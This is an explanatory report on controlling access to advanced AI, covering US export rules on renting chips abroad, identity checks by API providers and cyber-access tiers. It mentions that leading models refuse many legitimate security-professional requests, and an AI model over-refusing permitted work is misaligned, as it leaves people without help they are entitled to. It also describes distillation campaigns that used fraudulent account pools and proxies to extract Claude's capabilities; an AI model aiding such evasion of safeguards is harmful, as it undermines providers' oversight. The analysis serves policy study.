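Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from Anthropic's Claude models. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which developers routinely do with their own models. Anthropic objected that the three had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* explains that Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

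The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities* gives Anthropic's figures for each developer:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities that Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and using software tools and computers |
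| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating software tools |

Anthropic says the developers used commercial proxy services that resell access to leading models. These services ran large pools of accounts and spread traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. 3DTested reports that one service controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The more than 16 million exchanges average roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account's use would have had to be very strict to catch these accounts. Sign-up checks failed to keep them out. Anthropic noticed the campaigns later because the volume, structure and focus of the requests differed from normal use, but by then the developers had the answers.

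Better checks by Anthropic on the account holders might not have identified the developers either, because a proxy service could register the accounts under its own staff's real names. But a proxy with 20,000 accounts would need a great many real people to pass a strict check, which would at least make the business more expensive.

The evidence for all this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the three developers and is the only party with the full records. Outsiders can't confirm how it linked the accounts to each company. The three developers do not appear to have published detailed replies. It is unclear how much the copied answers improved their models. The number of exchanges is a poor guide, since DeepSeek accounts for only about 1 percent of the total.

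### Keeping the checks when access is resold

A supplier's contract can require a reseller to identify its customers, keep records and put the same terms into its contracts with any reseller below it. This is inexpensive, and it can bind a company in a country where American regulators have little power. But a reseller has the same financial reason as a cloud provider to admit too many customers, and each extra layer adds another company that might not keep its promise. If each of three resellers in a chain keeps its promise nine times out of ten, all three do so only about 73 percent of the time. Contracts also have little effect on people who never meant to keep them. For example, Anthropic's terms already prohibited what the proxy services were doing.

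Audits test whether the reseller has kept its promise. Commerce asked in 2024 whether to require them, either by outside firms or by the companies' own staff. They should work best on a neocloud with a handful of large customers, because an auditor can read every contract and compare it with the bills. An auditor who did this at Megaspeed in late 2024 could presumably have found Apex in a day. Auditing is harder when a reseller has many small customers. If ten of a reseller's 1,000 customers have false papers, an auditor who checks 50 files at random has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. The auditor also sees only the accounts that the reseller discloses.

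Making the original supplier liable for a reseller's failures would give the supplier a reason to do more than collect promises. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) summarises the US proposal as requiring providers to ensure that foreign resellers comply. The strength of this incentive depends on what the government has to prove. If a supplier is liable only for what it knew, it may prefer not to find out, although US export rules try to prevent this by treating deliberate avoidance as knowledge. If it is liable even for what it did not know, it will probably stop dealing with small resellers and those in risky countries, including honest ones, because checking them would cost more than they bring in. Some of their customers would then move to suppliers outside American control.

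Another weakness is that a customer refused by one supplier can go to the next, which shared lists of bad customers help address. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but its "no sell" list binds only Nvidia, and Commerce didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 17 months later. Faisal (2026), in *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, reports that the day after the listing, the Malaysian government announced it would advise every data center operator in the country not to host or serve the seven companies.

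Adding names to the list faster would lead to more mistakes, which can be serious for a company that suddenly loses all its suppliers. Commerce can add names without warning the companies or asking for comments first. Suppliers that search the list will also find only the names Commerce included. Its entry for Megaspeed gives the old name, "7Road International", as an alias, but its entry for Apex doesn't mention Alibaba. Because the US has suspended its rule extending listings to affiliates, a new subsidiary of Megaspeed with a new name would not automatically be covered before January 2027.

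## Renting chips abroad: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

When Alibaba paid its deposit to Megaspeed in June 2024, a Chinese company needed a US license to buy advanced Nvidia chips but could generally rent them in another country without one. Since the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, a seller of AI chips may need a license because of who will rent the chips, and a data center may need one before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

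### Why renting was legal

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to those controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A cloud customer receives the results of a calculation but not the machine that performed it. Similarly, BIS did not consider it an export to let a foreigner use software hosted on an American server, provided that the foreigner couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

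These opinions became much more important in October 2022, when the US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS tightened the restrictions a year later. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), sellers have needed a license since 17 November 2023 to supply these chips to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere. So a seller needed a license to supply 500 H100s to Tessaly Imaging, the hypothetical Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen, but Tessaly could rent the same chips from a data center in Singapore without one.

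### How much Chinese companies rented

The Wall Street Journal described two rentals of this kind in 2025. In one, an Indonesian telecoms company bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, in 32 racks, for use by INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. The chips total about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold in the new rule.

In the other, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 rented servers. The engineers' employer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As suppliers became more careful, it set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A data center that checked only the directors' passports would have found no link to China.

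Nobody has published a reliable total for such rentals. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips physically reached China, but that figure measures smuggling, not rental.

The business lost since the rule came out gives a very rough idea of the scale of Chinese rentals abroad. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. If all of that were Chinese rentals, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would pay for about 240,000 H100s for three years. That would be roughly a fifth to a quarter of the AI computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The true share could be lower, because some of the lost business may not have involved Chinese customers,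 or higher, because many rentals may have continued.

Chinese companies valued this access. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters report, citing three unnamed sources, that companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad a week before the rule took effect. Some had contacted data center operators, and a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in capacity overseas.

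### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to limit the number of chips in each country. It required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for approved data center operators, and put controls on the weights of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Close allies faced few limits, while most other countries could import roughly 50,000 H100s each over several years. Such a cap would have reduced the number of chips available for Chinese companies and everyone else to rent.

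The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the quotas covered mainstream products, including older chips, regardless of the buyer's purpose or how small the cluster was (SIA, 2025). In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The remote-access rule formally repeals it.

In guidance published at the same time, BIS warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use its chips to train AI for a company headquartered in a D:5 country, and that the AI would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. BIS also listed warning signs for chip sellers, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or a data center that could not confirm it had enough power and cooling for its order. It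 advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and where its parent company was located.

Repealing one rule by announcement led some companies to think that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries had lapsed too. BIS took until 31 May 2026 to publish guidance confirming that the requirement still applied.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by early December, when Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

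### How section 744.24 works

BIS issued the remote-access rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies and that BIS relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual steps. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

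The main provision, section 744.24, still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. Instead it regulates the supply of the chips. A supplier needs a license if all of the following are true:

1. The items are advanced AI chips, servers that contain them, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own is not included.
2. A data center will use them to provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau.
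3. The amount exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, or 758 H100s, at one data center or across linked ones.
4. The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction, which includes awareness of a high probability.
5. The computing power is for something other than a commercial recommender system, such as software that picks products for an online shop or posts for a social media feed.

The second condition applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States, so the operator of one in Norway needs to ask the same questions as the operator of one in Malaysia. The condition depends on where the customers come from, although Johnson's article describes the restricted data centers as being in arms-embargoed countries.

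The word "indirectly" is meant to cover resellers. If the data center rents to a neocloud in Jakarta, which rents to Tessaly, the computing power still reaches a company with a parent in Shenzhen. But a supplier several steps away may have no reason to know about Tessaly, in which case the fourth condition isn't met.

BIS can apply American law to a server in Norway because US export rules apply to the chips they cover wherever those chips are. The rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including Nvidia's, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. They usually ignore a small amount of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24 removes this allowance, so a foreign server containing a covered American chip is still subject to the rule.

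#### When a data center changes customers

A chip seller often can't know who will rent the chips, because a new data center may not have signed its tenants yet. Section 744.24 therefore also applies after the sale. If a data center buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the owner, the operator or another party making the change must get a license. Export lawyers call this an in-country transfer, which can include a change in how someone uses an item that stays in the same building. The duty applies to whoever has the chips at the time of the change, including a company that bought them second-hand.

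This part most resembles a KYC rule for cloud providers. The operator has to know enough about each large new customer to tell whether the license requirement applies, and it has to keep checking for changes. If Tessaly's Singaporean founders sold the company to the Shenzhen robot maker halfway through a contract for 1,000 H100s, the rental would start to require a license, even if no one moved a chip or signed a new lease.

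#### Recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could benefit China's largest internet companies, which run shops and video feeds for customers worldwide.

It also makes the operator responsible for judging what a customer does, which is much harder than verifying who the customer is. Suppose an online retailer from Hangzhou rents 2,000 H100s to improve its product recommendations and uses half of them to train a language model. Software that can tell training from inference wouldn't be enough, because recommender systems need training too. The operator would have to distinguish one kind of training from another, probably without access to the customer's code or data.

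#### Existing customers and license decisions

Data centers that were already serving covered customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying more chips. It is unclear whether an operator that continues without a license would also be breaking the law by using chips it already has to serve those customers.

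The deadline is tight, and an operator that applied for a license on the first day could still be waiting for a decision on the last day. Under its general rules, BIS has up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary license application or refer it to the president, and time spent waiting for information may not count toward that limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security will review license applications case by case, so refusal is not automatic. A license to serve a Chinese carmaker's design office seems easier to justify than one to serve a frontier AI developer. But no decisions are public yet, so a data center can't tell a Chinese customer how likely approval is, and the customer may look elsewhere.

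### Whether Chinese customers count together

Some law firms describe the threshold as a limit on each covered customer, and others as a limit on all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official explanation doesn't settle this, since it refers in one sentence to a significant volume of computing power for "an entity" and in others to significant volumes for "companies". The threshold is measured in "aggregate" TPP, which could mean the total for one customer's chips or for all covered customers' chips.

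Counting all Chinese customers together fits the rule's text somewhat better, because the rule measures a data center or group of linked data centers rather than an account. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which makes sense if the total for all such customers matters. A cautious operator will therefore count them together until BIS answers the question. An operator at 11.9 million TPP would then need a license to accept even a small Chinese startup.

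Whether data centers are linked matters just as much. They count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unlinked data centers would have 2,100 chips in total but stay under the limit at each site. Those chips could do a lot of useful work even without a fast connection between the sites, such as running a finished model for customers in different regions. The rule also gives operators a reason to keep their sites formally separate or to avoid connecting them.

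### What suppliers must find out about ownership

Data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. BIS lets each supplier decide what to ask instead of prescribing an identity check, but it can later argue that the supplier should have known the answer.

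In January 2026, BIS set more specific terms for licenses to sell certain AI chips to China itself (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The license applicant must also list the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parents are headquartered there.

| | 2024 cloud proposal | January 2026 conditions for sales to China | Remote-access rule |
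|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The cloud provider | The chip buyer, with the license applicant supplying a list | Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers |
| Method | A written program that covers a set list of details | "Rigorous" KYC procedures | "Robust" due diligence |
| Ownership test | 25 percent or substantial control | Ultimate parent's headquarters, for the list of remote users | Headquarters and ultimate parent, with a duty to look for any ownership or control |
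| What the government learns | That the provider has a program | The names of certain remote users | The customer, if someone applies for a license |

Flexible due diligence lets a supplier spend weeks on one suspicious customer and a few minutes on a well-known bank. A supplier that ignores obvious signs of Chinese ownership also can't defend itself by showing that it filled in the right form. But an honest data center operator in Jakarta has little guidance on how much work is enough. It might search the Singapore register, find Tessaly's holding company and stop there, or it might pay an investigator to trace the holding company's owners.

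The duty to investigate is also wider than the license requirement. Suppose a Shenzhen investor owned 30 percent of Tessaly and the company's Singaporean founders owned the rest. The supplier would have to look for that investor. But finding the investor wouldn't by itself mean that anyone needed a license, because Tessaly would be headquartered in Singapore and have no ultimate parent in China. Finding the investor might be a reason to ask whether they really controlled the company.

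A company can also move its headquarters, as Manus, an AI company that began in China, did when it moved to Singapore in 2025. If such a company has no Chinese parent, the test may no longer cover it, even if most of its founders and engineers are the same people. That may be the right result for a company that has truly left China, but suppliers will struggle to tell a real move from one made only on paper.

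### Licenses for five countries

The second part of the rule requires exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says have a higher than normal risk of diversion. It applies to exports of any size, and the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the US, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the new license requirement for these five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only that requirement, so an American cloud company that serves large Chinese customers from Malaysia is still subject to section 744.24.

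The two requirements combine as follows for a data center that is buying 1,000 H100s:

| Data center | If it serves no covered customers | If it will rent all 1,000 to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| American company's site in Malaysia | No license, but the exporter reports | License |
| Malaysian company's site in Malaysia | License | License |
| Japanese company's site in Japan | No license | License |
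| Any company's site in the United States | No license | Apparently no license |

The rule doesn't apply in the last row because selling chips within the United States isn't an export. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the US and use them from abroad. Renting from an American cloud provider at an American site appears to be legal for the same reason. The 2024 proposal would have made the provider identify such a customer, but it has never taken effect. The US government now has stricter rules for a Chinese company that rents in Malaysia than for one that rents in Virginia, although it could inspect the Virginia site much more easily.

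The exemption for American companies gives them a commercial advantage. A Malaysian neocloud with only Malaysian customers must wait for a license, while an American competitor in Malaysia can keep buying chips. This makes some sense if the purpose is to prevent smuggling, because American parent companies have more to lose from breaking US law, but it may look less reasonable to a government that wants its own AI industry.

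The public evidence for choosing these five countries is uneven. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence. Trade statistics offer some support for choosing Indonesia and Malaysia, but they don't explain the choice of Brazil. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it first ships it. Servers that went through Indonesia and Malaysia had average values of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. Ordinary servers can legally be sold to China, so not all of the gap is smuggling.

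BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or Entity List designations for the people involved. Five days after the rule took effect, Malaysia advised its data centers to avoid Megaspeed and six other listed companies, but it was responding to the listings rather than the rule.

### Suppliers have gone further than the rule

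Nvidia was already limiting rentals to Chinese customers before BIS acted. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners had to reserve 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers.

After the rule, some chip sellers reportedly told neoclouds that they would supply nothing if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies (CNBC, relayed in Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule allows rentals below 12 million TPP and offers licenses for larger ones. But a seller can't see how much computing power each tenant uses and gains nothing from a neocloud's Chinese business, so a total ban is cheaper for it than due diligence. Small Chinese companies doing harmless work lose access along with the frontier developers.

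Nanos and colleagues describe other reports of disruption. According to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

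It is hard to separate the effects of section 744.24 from those of the new licenses for the five countries, or from the scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed. For example, a Malaysian data center that can't get its servers may have no Chinese customers. Some of the $12.58 billion in lost business is only delayed and could return if BIS grants licenses.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may adapt by training models in China and running them overseas. The rule also covers running models, but that work is easier than training to divide among small sites that each stay below the threshold. Training in China would also increase demand for Huawei's chips, the outcome Egan and Heim feared from a complete ban on rentals.

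### Were earlier rentals illegal?

BIS makes claims in the rule about whether past data center projects with Chinese users were legal. Morrison Foerster calls them "significant but contestable". The claims matter a great deal to companies that built data centers for Chinese tenants believing that renting was allowed.

The disagreement is probably about the meaning of the word "for". Since 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. If a neocloud in Malaysia bought 5,000 chips only because a Chinese company had promised to rent them, BIS could argue that the chips were for the Chinese company from the beginning. The neocloud could reply that it bought the chips for itself and sold a service, which the 2009 and 2014 opinions placed outside export controls.

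Both arguments have some force. A data center built around a single tenant, which pays a large deposit before the chips arrive, looks a lot like a purchase, unlike a cloud provider's service to hundreds of customers, one of which happens to be Chinese. But BIS had years to explain the difference and left its old opinions in place. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, it even assured bona fide data center operators who otherwise complied with the rules that they didn't have to stop their ongoing activities (BIS, 2026). Punishing a company for relying on statements like these would seem unfair unless it had also hidden who its customer was.

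### Can BIS enforce it?

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS now has to interpret, according to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Outside authorship doesn't affect the rule's legal force, but it may help explain why a basic question like how to count customers has no clear answer.

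Staffing is a more serious problem. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Even with several more, inspections would be slow. Inspectors can check for smuggling by counting the chips in a building, but to check for an illegal rental they need contracts, payment records and log-ins, and then have to trace the tenant's owners through company registers in several countries. Bureaucracy Times questions whether more license requirements will help as much as better enforcement of the existing ones, and notes that BIS hasn't explained how it will measure success.

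BIS can compensate for some of this by making suppliers check on their customers. Nvidia and the server makers have far more contact with data centers than BIS does, and the threat of penalties has already made them cautious. An operator in Malaysia with no American staff or property may not fear a US fine, but it will need new chips in two or three years and would struggle to get them if it were on the Entity List. The threat of being listed matters much less to an operator that was set up to serve one Chinese customer and never plans to buy again.

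## How API providers verify developers and companies

A Chinese company that can't rent enough chips abroad may still try to use an American model through an API. API providers have one advantage over cloud providers, because they receive the text of every request. Suppose Tessaly Imaging spends a month having a model summarise X-ray reports, then starts asking it for working attacks on hospital software. An API provider could notice the change and refuse the next request, while a cloud provider renting chips to Tessaly would see only that the chips were busy.

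API providers often can't tell from a request what the user intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from an intruder looking for a way in. A filter strict enough to stop the intruder will also block the programmer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals have had high refusal rates from the leading models.

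Knowing who the user is can help settle such cases. BlueDot contrasts a genuine security firm looking for weaknesses at a bank with an unknown organisation in North Korea that wants the same help. Verifying identity also makes bans more effective, since a person who loses an account can get a new email address much more easily than a new passport. And a provider that refuses to serve certain countries, or companies with owners there, needs to know who its customers are because it can't apply that policy by reading their requests.

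### OpenAI's organization verification

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations using its API. Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI attributed the checks to a small minority of developers who were breaking its usage policies (*OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). OpenAI had also recently announced that it would remove the accounts of some users from China and North Korea, according to Biometric Update (2025, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*).

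Developers could keep using OpenAI's API without an ID, but they could not use some models, including the image generator GPT Image 1. Even a customer in Tier 5, OpenAI's highest spending level, posted on the company's developer forum that it had received an error message when it tried to use the model without verification.

The current procedure, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, is broader:

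1. OpenAI prompts a customer to verify before it can use certain products, models or programs. It may check the business, a person or both. Advertisers currently need only the business check.
2. For the business check, the customer gives its legal name, address and contact details, and describes its activities or how it plans to use OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for a tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant has authority to act for the company. It may then compare the answers with public registers and screen the company for risk.
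3. For the identity check, a person photographs an original government ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Passports, driving licences and residence permits are acceptable. Scans and digital licences are not.
4. OpenAI approves the application, declines it or asks for more. Approval for one product doesn't necessarily open another.

Tessaly could probably pass verification, because its documents are genuine and its managing director has a real passport. OpenAI's risk screening might reveal the parent company in Shenzhen, but the listed requirements don't include an ownership chart.

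The limit on reusing an ID has become stricter. In 2025 one ID could verify one organization every 90 days, so one person could verify four or five in a year. Now each person can verify only one account or organization. A banned user who wants to return must find someone else willing to show their face and passport, which is an obstacle for a business that depends on thousands of accounts. The limit also inconveniences a consultant who sets up API accounts for five small clinics.

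Honest applicants can fail verification over small mistakes. On OpenAI's forum, the developer ryanlldridge described submitting a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical ID. OpenAI rejected it, and the site then showed a message that verification was no longer available. OpenAI doesn't let its staff override a result or explain a particular decision. Customers can retry or appeal only where the product offers that option, though they keep whatever access they had before.

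Avivah Litan, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025), pointed out that OpenAI was verifying organizations, not individual users. One employee's passport can therefore give an entire company access to a model. Litan thought preventing misuse also required profiling users.

### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI runs a separate program for people whose security work its ordinary safeguards would block. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of the Daybreak group of products. At the time, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said the company wanted very few users to need the program and planned to replace most account checks with checks on individual requests. So far, though, better models have increased the need for account checks. By April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had announced more tiers and an expansion to thousands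 of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI now has two tiers above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and companies for what OpenAI describes as defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but generally not from stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Those need Daybreak Red, which OpenAI now offers only to businesses, with a few exceptions. Red also includes GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval.

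OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models respond to advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access, which removed the filters around the model but did not stop the model itself from refusing. GPT-5.6 Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0 percent. The test did not measure whether the resulting attacks worked. Still, for requests of this kind, nearly all the extra risk came with Red, and a criminal who got Blue access would have gained very little.

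#### How individuals and companies apply

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, which is a small device containing a secret that nobody can copy off it. To log in, the user connects the key, which signs a message for the genuine website, so a stolen password alone isn't enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives the deadline for existing members as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI later listed it as 1 October.

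A company goes through more steps, set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*:

1. The owner of the company's account applies for Blue or asks its OpenAI representative about Red.
2. If OpenAI requires a business check, Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the company's contact to carry it out.
3. OpenAI reviews whether the company is eligible and suitable. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.
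4. The company's administrators switch on access for particular employees or projects. It is off by default, and the company can't use it for its own customers' traffic.
5. For Red, employees must sign in through the company's central login system. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also normally come from internet addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI's terms for the program make the customer responsible for everything that happens under its approved accounts. Customers may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent, and they must report suspected misuse immediately. A customer that breaks the terms must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, without the usual cap. This gives a large security company a strong reason to guard its accounts, but it gives little reason to a shell company with no assets.

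Security vendors can apply to a separate OpenAI partner program to use trusted access in products for their own customers. OpenAI must rely partly on these vendors to identify the final users. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes the program's June launch.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in Daybreak's verification process, and told the affected users to apply again. OpenAI did not say in its apology whether the fault had let unverified people in.

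### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic's terms barred people from using Claude in China even before September 2025, when Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. The new rule applies to any company whose ownership puts it under the control of a place where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time that a US AI company had limited sales to China, but Anthropic had already restricted use there, and the 2025 change added ownership as a criterion.

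Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. It also worried that these companies would use Claude's answers to train competing models. The first argument depends on a parent's power over its subsidiary, so a test based on control makes sense. However, such a test doesn't distinguish a Singapore subsidiary that only reads X-rays from one whose work poses a greater risk.

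The ban clearly applies to Tessaly because its Shenzhen parent indirectly owns all of it. The banks' 25 percent test would not reveal that connection. If a Shenzhen company owned only 30 percent of Tessaly, the majority test would not be met, and Anthropic would have to decide whether the investor controlled Tessaly in some other way.

Finding a company's owner is harder. Anthropic's standard business check asks for a company's legal name, address and registration number. With Tessaly's number, a reviewer could find its holding company in Singapore's register and then look up who owns that company. But a reviewer who only confirmed that Tessaly existed would approve it. A barred company that buys access through a proxy service may never face the check.

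### Identity checks on Claude

TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was starting to ask some Claude users for government ID. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask for ID when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine account checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Persona carries out the check. An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone representing a company must also provide the company's details.

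Anthropic gives users several attempts at its identity check, and those who still fail can ask the company to review their case. OpenAI is less forgiving, as its staff can't override a result. Users who pass Anthropic's check can still be banned later for misuse. Bans have a separate appeal process, in which users send a form to Anthropic's safeguards team.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's security tiers

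In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It instead chose a group of organisations to use the model for cyber defence in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Fortune (2026) reports that about 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access.

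Anthropic hardly needed identity documents to verify a company like Apple. It vetted partners by choosing them itself, which probably worked well because they were few and well known. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It said it couldn't yet release such a model to everyone because, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

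Invitations don't scale to the thousands of smaller firms that also defend computer systems. Anthropic now takes applications through its Cyber Verification Program, which gained three tiers in October 2026. The following details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Work it is for | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, handling break-ins, confirming software flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
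| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks and development of attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks | Organisations | 25 | None |

Project Glasswing's members move into the top tier without a new review. Anthropic and the US government jointly review all other applications to that tier. The government had gone further in June, when it barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

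Red Team applicants must show that they do this work. An established testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a recent software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

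These requirements test more than identity. A criminal could buy a year-old shell company cheaply and put up a website in an afternoon, but would find it harder to recruit two certified testers and produce a convincing client. The requirements don't prove good intentions, however, because a skilled attacker may also hold the required certificates.

An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons Anthropic may reject a genuine organisation. Anthropic may be unable to confirm what the organisation does, or may think a government could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

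### When a cloud company resells the model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models alongside their own services. This could create a gap, because the cloud company holds the customer's account while the developer understands the model's risks. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request when someone reaches its models through another company's platform.

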